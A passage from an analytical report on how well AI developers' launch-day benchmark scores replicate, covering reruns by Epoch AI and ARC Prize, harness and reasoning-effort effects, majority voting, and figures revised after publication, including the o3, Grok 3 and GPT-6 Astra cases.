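GPT-5's standard errors give an estimate of that randomness. The formula for right-or-wrong items gives a standard error of 2.6 points for a single pass, while Epoch reports 2.2. If Epoch averaged 16 runs, Miller's variance split implies that randomness in the answers contributes about 1.4 points to the standard error of a single pass and 0.3 points to that of Epoch's average. In that case, nearly all of Epoch's 2.2 points comes from the choice of questions.

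The differences in the table are smaller than the standard errors would suggest. The typical z-score is about 0.6 in size, but it would be about 1 if those standard errors described the noise in the differences. A more sensitive test estimates the noise from the spread of the differences themselves. For the seven developers' own scores, this gives an average difference of 1.1 points, with a 95% range of 0.2 to 2.1. With Mistral included, the average is 0.7 and the range is −0.7 to 2.0. This is some evidence that developers' scores on this test are about a point too high, but it depends on leaving out Mistral's model.

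A small amount of selection could produce a one-point difference. If randomness in the answers has a standard error of 1.4 points, a developer who ran the test three times and published the best result would overstate the score by 1.2 points on average. A slightly better prompt could have the same effect. Epoch also considered whether developers had the model answer each question many times and counted the most common answer, but found no evidence of this.

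The true difference could be larger than the table suggests, for two reasons. If Epoch AI used its own scores to decide which model was each developer's best, it would have tended to choose models whose scores in those runs were raised by luck. Testers may also adjust their setup until it reproduces the published score. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes this as normal when testing open models through outside hosting companies, because a mismatch often means the host has made a mistake. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it makes the second score less independent of the first.

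The table also leaves out a large disagreement on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch believes different settings caused the gap, but says it is hard to tell which ones because testers often do not report their prompt and temperature. The eight-model comparison includes only one model per developer, and Anthropic's is the later Claude Opus 4.1, so this case does not affect the average.

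*Close, But How Close?* found an even smaller typical difference in a larger collection of scores, matching developers' results with outside tests of the same models up to March 2026. Its methods page, *How We Built This*, describes +0.2 points as typical of the average difference it found. Only 15 benchmarks had enough matched scores to use. The study used a language model to decide which model names and test names referred to the same thing, and its own audit found 27 problems with the method. It also excluded any pair whose difference was more than three standard deviations from the average for its benchmark. This protects the average from typing errors, but it could also remove the rare large failures that matter most to someone relying on a single launch-day score.

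### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known of these failures involved o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. The announcement included a result on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch built the benchmark with funding from OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 had scored just over 25%, while earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored below 2%.

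Epoch tested the released model and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

This fall is far too large to be due to luck. A score of 25% on the 180 problems that OpenAI apparently used has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and a score of 10% on Epoch's 290 problems has one of about 1.8 points. The 15-point difference would be about four standard errors if the two tests shared no problems, and the fact that they shared some makes chance even less plausible. Picking the best of several runs could not produce such a gap either. For a model whose true score is 10%, a result of 25% on 180 problems would be nearly seven standard errors too high, while the best of 50 equally good candidates is on average only 2.25 standard errors too high.

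Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible causes of the difference between OpenAI's result and Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed the model more computation for each problem, or used a different set of problems. OpenAI seems to have used a November 2024 version with 180 problems, while Epoch used a February 2025 version with 290.

The change of problems probably doesn't explain the drop by itself. A score above 25% on the original 180 problems means that o3 solved at least 46. Epoch made only ten problems public when it prepared the later set, so if the rest of the 180 stayed in it, at least 36 of the 46 did too. If o3 could still solve those 36, it would have scored at least 12% on the 290 problems, even if it failed every new one. Its score could have fallen close to 10% only if the new problems were almost impossible for it.

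There is better evidence that the amount of computation and the model version affected the score. A TechCrunch report, republished by BusinessGhana, quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying in December that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering). Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said after the release that the company had optimised the public version for speed and practical uses, and that this might change its benchmark results.

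Epoch also tested o3 under a tight limit on how much text a model could read and write on each problem. In November 2025 it raised that limit tenfold, to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because models were reaching the old limit more and more often. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the old limit lowered o3's score, although the available figures do not show how much.

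OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which according to the TechCrunch report matched Epoch's figure for the released model. OpenAI had published a range, and the selection came from its presentation and the press coverage, which emphasised the top of that range.

o3-mini, a smaller model, had a similar gap. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, repeats a report by the researcher Yafah Edelman that OpenAI gave o3-mini's score as 32% when it could use the programming language Python, while Epoch's test gave 11%.

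Some critics suspected a different cause, because OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI says that OpenAI owns the 300 core problems and has access to them and their solutions, apart from a held-out set. It also admits that it should have communicated the relationship more clearly. This access makes contamination possible, but contamination does not explain the fall very well, because a model that had learned the answers would also have done well on any of those problems in Epoch's test. However, the released model was not the one from December, so this does not rule out contamination in the earlier model.

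Both scores also came from a flawed set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch's finding that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. Wrong answer keys would have lowered both of o3's scores, so they probably don't explain much of the gap. But neither 25% nor 10% accurately measured the share of sound problems that o3 could solve.

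### The preview and the released model on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's December announcement also featured ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require the model to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the outside foundation that runs the benchmark, produced the launch-day score by testing the preview of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 75.7% within the $10,000 cost limit for the foundation's public leaderboard, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

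The released model did much worse on the same test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, well below the preview's lower figure.

ARC Prize lists five differences between the two versions, based partly on what OpenAI told it:

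- The released model is a different model from the preview.
- It can also take in images, while the preview handled only text.
- The amount of computation that the preview used is not available to customers.
- OpenAI said that the preview's training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. It did not train the released model directly on the benchmark, although some of the public puzzles had probably found their way into its data.
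- OpenAI adjusted the released model for chat and other products.

The first three and the last would be enough to explain a large fall without any luck or misconduct. The fourth is harder to judge. Developers can legitimately train on the public training puzzles, which exist for that purpose, but the released model was not trained on them. The preview's advantage may therefore have been partly a skill at this particular kind of puzzle.

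Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, argues that the episode shows the demonstration was misleading, and that nobody should take OpenAI's video presentations seriously until outsiders have checked them. He is right that customers could not buy what they had seen, but an outside group, ARC Prize, had run the December ARC test itself. An outside test at launch can accurately measure a system that the public never gets. Meta did something similar with Llama 4, promoting scores from a different version than the one it gave developers.

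ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high reasoning effort, but many of the requests failed or timed out. o3 returned answers for 37 of the 100 puzzles and solved 82% of those. This doesn't replicate the December result, despite the similar score, because the 37 puzzles were probably easier than the rest. Puzzles that finished early had higher success rates than those that finished later, and weaker settings tended to fail on the missing ones. ARC Prize therefore left the result off its leaderboard. If it had counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, as it did for the medium run, the score would have been about 30%.

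Failures like these can also make a rerun's score too low. When Epoch AI first tested a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, connection errors persisted on 21 of the 290 problems after at least ten retries each, and Epoch marked those problems as wrong. The reported score was 10%, and the errors could have lowered it by up to 7 percentage points. A later run did not have these errors. Epoch also tested several hosting companies and found that they served a newer open model noticeably worse than an established one. Because testers want to publish quickly, the first reruns appear when these faults are most common. An early rerun may therefore understate a model's performance, even if later tests would match the developer's reported score.

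Two runs can produce the same score even when the model solves different problems in each. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the same 48 especially difficult problems, one through the web application and the other through Epoch's harness. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but only four of these were the same. Counting every problem solved in either run would have given eight, or 17%, which is one way extra computation can raise a score.

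### Claimed gains on small mathematics tests

The largest systematic set of reruns covers models from academic and open-source teams, not the leading companies. In early 2025, many such teams trained small public models further on mathematics and reported higher scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested whether these gains were real.

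Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured the noise by running each of nine models 20 times on three mathematics tests. The models had about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Between runs they changed only the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, but their later results table has mostly lower figures for AIME 2024, between about 3 and 8 points, so 15 points seems to be an extreme rather than a typical figure.

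Their starting model for many of the comparisons, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. For 30 right-or-wrong problems, the binomial standard error at that score is 8.3 points. Randomness in the answers therefore accounts for about a third of the variance, and the choice of problems for the other two-thirds. Averaging ten runs would reduce the noise from the answers to 1.5 points but leave the noise from the choice of problems at about 6.7.

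For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran all the models in the same harness on the same type of rented computer. They chose the best settings for each model and let it write long enough to finish its answers. They ran the AIME tests and the 40-problem AMC 2023 with ten seeds each, and three longer tests with three seeds each. Using the same hardware matters because moving the same model between five computing clusters had changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

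The table shows each selected model's gain over the model it started from. Reinforcement learning here means rewarding a model for correct answers, and supervised fine-tuning means training it to imitate worked solutions, usually from a larger model.

| Model | Further training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | +2.6 | +0.4 |
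| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| s1.1 (7B) | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 | +13.7 |
| OpenThinker (7B) | Supervised fine-tuning | +18.2 | +18.7 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. Of the models made by applying reinforcement learning to the small DeepSeek R1, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks. Gains from supervised fine-tuning were much more reproducible, and OpenThinker's gain was just as large on the following year's problems.

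LIMR and Oat-Zero gained on AIME 2024, but these gains disappeared on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that a model improves on particular problems without improving at the subject. The 2025 problems were also harder, since the starting models' scores fell too, but this does not easily explain why DeepScaleR and OpenThinker kept their whole advantage. LIMR and Oat-Zero also had plenty of room to improve, because their starting model got under 9% of the 2025 problems right.

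Hochlehnert and colleagues are probably too harsh on some of the other models. They argue partly that the reported improvements are within the range of scores that the starting model gets with different seeds. That is a fair objection to a claim based on one run, but an average over ten runs is much less noisy. STILL-3's average on AIME 2024 was 6.0 points higher than the starting model's, or about 2.6 standard errors if seeds are the only source of noise. They say that STILL-3 did not improve significantly, but it seems to have made a real gain on one set of 30 problems and little or none on the next.

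Luck with seeds does not explain every failure either. The Open-RS developers say they averaged 32 attempts per problem, which would reduce the noise from random variation between answers to less than one point. Most of the missing 10 to 15 points must have another cause, such as an unfairly low score for the starting model, the choice of checkpoint or different settings.

Later work supports the advice to average many runs. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports results for finished models that answered each AIME 2024 problem 32 times. Repeating the whole procedure with three seeds gave standard deviations of only 0.7 to 1.2 points, close to the 0.9 points that the earlier results would predict (5 points divided by the square root of 32).

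Researchers can also repeat the training itself, which adds another source of chance variation. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares three training runs on the same 175 problems for models that learned from their own answers. One method treated the model's most common answer as correct. In the first run, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11, but in the second it gained 19 and lost 29, and in the third it gained 18 and lost 24. A team that stopped after the first run would have announced an improvement. A second method, STaR, produced a net gain in all three runs.

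The number of training runs needed to confirm a small gain is surprisingly large. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works from a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs. At that level a 5-point gain needs 16 runs, a 3-point gain needs 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. These numbers match a standard formula:

runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

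Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gain. The constants correspond to an 80% chance of detecting the gain in a test at the 5% significance level.

Some tasks are noisier still. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) is about training models to operate websites, and in its worst case the success rate varied by about 30 points between training runs. With that much noise, a method that truly adds 7.7 points would appear to lower the success rate in 33% to 44% of single-run comparisons. An earlier draft wrongly concluded, from 14 failures in 14 trials on one task, that this kind of training could not fix the problem. When the researchers repeated one of the methods with five seeds, the success rates were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%.

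If a company gets lucky in a training run and releases that model, though, the model really is that good, and an independent rerun of the test will confirm its score. But the claim that the company's new method caused the improvement may fail to replicate.

### How rarely anyone checks

These comparisons require somebody to have repeated the test, and for most models nobody has. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. The reports were drawn at random from 64 eligible ones linked from the documentation of a widely used software library. Only eight of the 40 included any third-party evaluation. Fewer may have included independent reruns, since the count appears to include an outside survey of human preferences in the Mistral 7B report.

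Developers reran rivals' models under the same conditions as their own for eight reports, and copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere for 22. Four reports mentioned more than one training run or gave the spread between runs, but none of the 26 published since 2024 did. Two AI models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements. A program checked that their quotations were genuine, but no human has checked the coding. The sample excludes models without a linked paper, which probably have even less documentation.

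Launch-day reports can hardly include tests that outsiders run later, so those have to be found in the wider public record. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs.

Most of these results would also be hard to repeat. Reuel and colleagues looked for a minimal set of details: the temperature, the maximum answer length and, for tests in which a model carries out a task in several steps, the harness and its limits. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers' contained none. Some of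 the missing details may be in documents that the database did not capture, but a reader comparing scores in the usual places would not see them.

Reuel and colleagues also compared scores where more than one organisation had reported them. In 94 of 181 such groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. This result is hard to compare with Epoch's on GPQA Diamond, where the agreement looks much better. The threshold ignores sampling noise, so the scores from two honest runs of a 30-item test could easily differ by more than that. The groups also include scores from different test setups, and the count does not show whether the developer's score was higher.

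The available reruns are not a random sample of launch-day scores. Testers choose models that people are talking about, and failed replications attract more attention than successful ones. o3's 15-point gap became famous, while Grok 4's half-point difference on GPQA Diamond got little attention. The large matched collections, however, favour well-known models on standard tests with simple instructions, where a rerun is easy and a developer who exaggerated would soon be caught. Reuel and colleagues found that scores reported only by developers were most common in general benchmarks and in those where a model acts over many steps. The choice of harness also affects scores most in these multi-step tests.

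## How much of the gap comes from the test setup?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published that score the same day alongside a second score of 62.7%. It ran both tests itself, with the same model and the same set of games, and nearly all of the difference came from the harness.

### One model, two harnesses

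ARC-AGI-3 consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model has to explore each game, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and plan its moves. The score depends on both success and efficiency, which ARC Prize measures by comparing the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for the people who completed it.

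A game can last for hundreds of moves, so a model's score depends a lot on what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses that handle memory differently. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a developer has built for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long.

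ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness, on games that it does not publish:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
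| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost in every row. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than it did at its best with the standard harness. By contrast, o3's best ARC-AGI-1 score took 172 times as much computation as its lower one.

The standard scores mostly rise with effort, but the score with no reasoning is twice the score at low effort. Perhaps a model with reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in visible notes, which this harness lets it keep. Chance may also have contributed, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

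OpenAI had noticed the memory problem five weeks earlier, when it investigated the low scores of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction turned on, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much output.

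OpenAI's launch table for Astra nevertheless mixed the two setups. It listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, but not that Sol and Opus 5 had used the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparable scores for Astra and Sol are 62.7% and 7.8%, and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage had missed this.

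With the standard harness, Astra's lead over Sol was therefore 55 points rather than 92, assuming ARC Prize did not change the harness between the two tests. That is still a large improvement. The lead might be different if both models had the adapter, but OpenAI reran Sol only on the public games, and scores on the two sets of games are not interchangeable. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet Sol did better on them even with the official harness.

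### The highest of six results

OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort," so its published score is also the highest of the six adapter scores. It is 1.6 points above their average of 98.3%.

Some of that difference is probably luck. More reasoning made little difference with the adapter. The two highest effort levels both scored lower than high effort, and extra high scored the same as medium. The six scores have a standard deviation of about 1.0 points. If the six settings were equally good, the best would score about 1.3 points above the average by chance, which is close to what happened. In that case, a second run at high effort would score about 98.3% on average.

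The 62.7% was also the highest of six results, but mostly because it came from a better setting. Scores with the standard harness rise by 45 points between low and max effort, so a rerun at max effort should score about the same. Regression to the mean might lower the launch-day score of 99.9% by one or two points, while switching to the standard harness would lower it by at least 37.

A draft OpenAI gave to journalists before the launch had a different figure, 98.6%, which is exactly the adapter score at max effort. Judging by the match, OpenAI probably used the max-effort score first and then replaced it with the higher score from high effort, but it has not confirmed this. The company told Fortune that it always checks evaluations before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal.

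### Figures that changed after publication

Other figures changed after OpenAI first published the announcement. For the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. OpenAI put the page online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it and then republished it. The company would not disclose why, but said the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures. The table shows the changes Forlini found and the figures on the page by 5 September.

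| Model and test | First version | Later version | By 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, ExploitBench with recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
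| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Several changes on the first day made Astra look better. Its hallucination rate on an internal test halved, and two competing scores on FrontierMath fell while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. But Sol's ExploitBench score rose, which narrowed Astra's lead, and both changes on HealthBench, a medical test, favoured Anthropic.

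TNW says the changes went mostly one way, which is fair for the version most people saw on launch day, but OpenAI later reversed the largest ones. Between the first version and the one from 5 September, Astra gained 0.2 points on one coding test, while the two Anthropic models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on the medical test. Anyone who copied the table on launch evening would still have had a misleading comparison.

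OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. It said the changes were fixes meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. This is plausible for the FrontierMath scores. The published percentages fit a test of 41 problems, on which Fable 5.1's ten-point drop would be a difference of only four problems.

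Sol scored either 5.5% or 11.5% on ExploitBench, depending on a setting that few readers would have known about. OpenAI told Fortune that the 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy. A later note on the launch page attributed the 5.5% to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and said that Sol had reached 11.5% "at similar settings" when it hit fewer limits.

Outside researchers disagreed about how suspicious to be. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions to raise their scores, and that doing so is quick and good for marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for the hallucination test did not give the number of items. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on evaluation, was not surprised by the updates, since the checkpoint, settings, harness and grading are usually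 still changing in the final days. He wanted companies to report what had changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score. The archived pages show which figures OpenAI published but not how many runs it could choose from, so they can't resolve the disagreement.

### How setup faults lower a score

Setup matters even for a simple test. Epoch AI's newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard compares four public programs for running GPQA Diamond. The programs use differently worded instructions, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same program varied by about as much.

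Harnesses make a bigger difference when a model has to use tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own programming interface and the standard one many testers use.

Outside testers also depend on the company that hosts the model. Epoch AI sent the same questions to several hosts of open models and found a variety of faults:

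- Some hosts refused requests because there were too many.
- Some returned empty answers or cut them off before the agreed limit.
- One did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels.
- Occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of space.

Most of these faults can only lower a score. For example, a missing answer lowers the score if the tester counts it as wrong, as ARC Prize does on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Some faults raise the score instead, such as when a model with web access finds the answers online.

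New models, such as GLM-4.6 in Epoch AI's comparison, suffer most because hosting companies have had less time to find the bugs in the software that runs them. Timeouts are also more common at high reasoning effort, according to ARC Prize, and those are the settings at which a new model usually does best. An early independent score may therefore rise later without any change in the model. (In a safety test, the same error could make a dangerous model look harmless.)

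Access faults make it harder to check developers' scores by rerunning their tests. Suppose a model's real score is 80%, the developer reports 80%, and an outside tester loses 5% of the answers to access faults. If missing answers are marked wrong, the outside score will be 76%, and an observer might take the four-point gap for exaggeration or regression to the mean. The tester can check whether the faults caused the gap by counting the missing answers and running those items again.

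### Astra's flat result on an independent index

One of Astra's first independent results was disappointing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and combines the results into an index, gave Astra 61.2 points, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. In its launch-day text, preserved in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, the firm described the two OpenAI models' performance as "similar".

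TNW reports that Artificial Analysis replaced the index the following day with a version that has harder tasks and more private test sets. Artificial Analysis (2026, revised 9 September) gives Astra 53 points on the new index, six more than Sol and level with Fable 5.1. The new scores are lower because the tasks are harder, so only the gaps between models can be compared with those on the old index.

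Neither result appears to be a mistake. When Astra could not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time, down from 92%, and it did better on long office projects. But it did worse than Sol on several other tests, including customer support for a bank, and in the first index the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A large improvement can therefore fail to show up in an index because of which tests the index includes and how it weights them.

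Artificial Analysis also ran some tests with the same names as ones in OpenAI's launch table:

| Test | Astra, OpenAI | Sol, OpenAI | Astra, Artificial Analysis | Sol, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 59% | 40% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, in OpenAI's Codex harness | – | – | 56% | 37% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1% | 72.7% | 68% | 72% |
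| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 69% | 60% |

On Terminal-Bench, both of Artificial Analysis's scores for Astra are within two points of OpenAI's, so this launch-day result held up well. On DeepSWE, Astra went from slightly ahead of Sol to slightly behind it. The firm's AutomationBench scores are much higher than OpenAI's, by 28 points for Astra, because the firm built its own implementation of the test. A reader who didn't know that might conclude that OpenAI had understated Astra's score.

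### One attempt or sixty-four

Developers can also raise a score by giving a model many attempts at each item. This caused a public argument in February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported 93.3% on the mathematics test AIME 2025 "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Cons@64 means that the model answered each problem 64 times and xAI marked only its most common answer. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives 77.3% for Grok 3 without this procedure. The difference is about five of the test's 30 problems.

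Voting helps when a model's wrong answers vary enough that the right answer is the most common. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and gives many different wrong answers in the rest. A single attempt earns 0.4 marks on average. Over 64 attempts, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common, so voting earns the full mark. But if the model gives the same wrong answer in the other 60% of attempts, voting reduces the expected mark to less than 0.1. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary widely.

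xAI's chart set Grok 3's voting score beside a single-attempt score for o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available reasoning model in the comparison. An OpenAI employee accused xAI of publishing misleading results, according to a TechCrunch report reposted by Kowatek, while the xAI co-founder Igor Babushkin defended the company. Tech Edition (2025) reports that both Grok 3 models were behind o3-mini-high when each model had one attempt. Babushkin replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too, although those had mainly compared OpenAI's own models with each other.

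xAI had named the method in its post, and there is no reason to doubt the 93.3%. The chart just did not support the claim that Grok 3 was better than its rival. An independent researcher later made a chart with voting scores for nearly all the models, which was a fairer comparison.

An outsider who gave Grok 3 one attempt per problem should have expected a score of about 77%, even if xAI had been neither lucky nor dishonest. The 16-point drop from the launch score would not have been regression to the mean, and allowing 64 attempts per problem would probably have reversed it.

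Some tests count an item as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. SRE-Bench tasks involve working out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of them in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher score is useful to someone who can check each attempt and discard the failures, but 88.0% is the relevant score for someone who has to rely on the first answer.

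### Should developers choose the setup?

OpenAI argues that a test should use the same settings as its customers. It trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning as they work, which is how they run in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. A harness that erases the reasoning after every move therefore tests the model under conditions it was not trained for. A high score under fair conditions proves that the model can do the task, while a low score may only mean that the tester did not find the right setup. The Astra results support this argument, since it would be wrong to conclude from the 62.7% score that the model could not solve the remaining games.

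A harness can contain part of the solution, which weakens this argument. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness made by hand for a particular game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score therefore depended heavily on the people who wrote the harness.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that are designed for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that are available to all of a developer's customers and were not created for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's two settings seem to qualify, because they are part of its ordinary products. Chollet acknowledges that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons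 less equal, but he finds this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize argues that a common harness makes the comparison between models fair. If each developer uses its own, a higher score could come from a better model or from more work on the harness. Epoch AI similarly warns that customising a harness for each model can turn into tuning the harness to the test.

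But the same harness can put some models at a disadvantage. The Decoder raises the possibility that ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. A model trained to keep its reasoning will also lose more when the harness deletes it than a model trained without that feature. A common harness gives every model the same conditions, but the resulting ranking applies to that harness and could change with another.

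A common harness does have one practical advantage, because it can still separate models after the best setups have brought them all close to full marks. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a vendor's report about its own software, describes a harness that let Claude Opus 5 search a record of the game and write and run its own programs. Opus 5 scored 99.95% on what appear to be the 25 public games, compared with its official 30.16%. It looks as good as Astra with that much help from tools, but Astra's score is twice as high when both use the standard harness.

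A common harness is better for choosing between models, provided that it does not disable features some of them depend on. The developer's setup is more useful for finding out what a model can do, if it is general-purpose and available to customers. Neither purpose justifies comparing one model's score in its best setup with another's in the standard one. ARC Prize now labels its results by harness and reports them separately, but the mixed comparison is still easy to make because the summary list on its *Results* page puts GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column.

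## Do scores fall on new questions of the same kind?

Part of a model's score may come from contamination or a lucky fit to the particular questions, and a rerun on the same questions will reproduce that part. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind can expose it. When researchers did this, scores fell by up to 15 points in image recognition and up to 8 points in school mathematics. But the new images were harder than the originals, and the leading models' mathematics scores barely fell.

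### Separating a harder test from an inflated score

To copy a benchmark, researchers repeat its recipe. They draw on the same source of material, give the same instructions to the people who write or label the items, and run the same models on both tests. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide the change in a model's score into three parts:

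old score − new score = (old score − T₁) + (T₁ − T₂) + (T₂ − new score)

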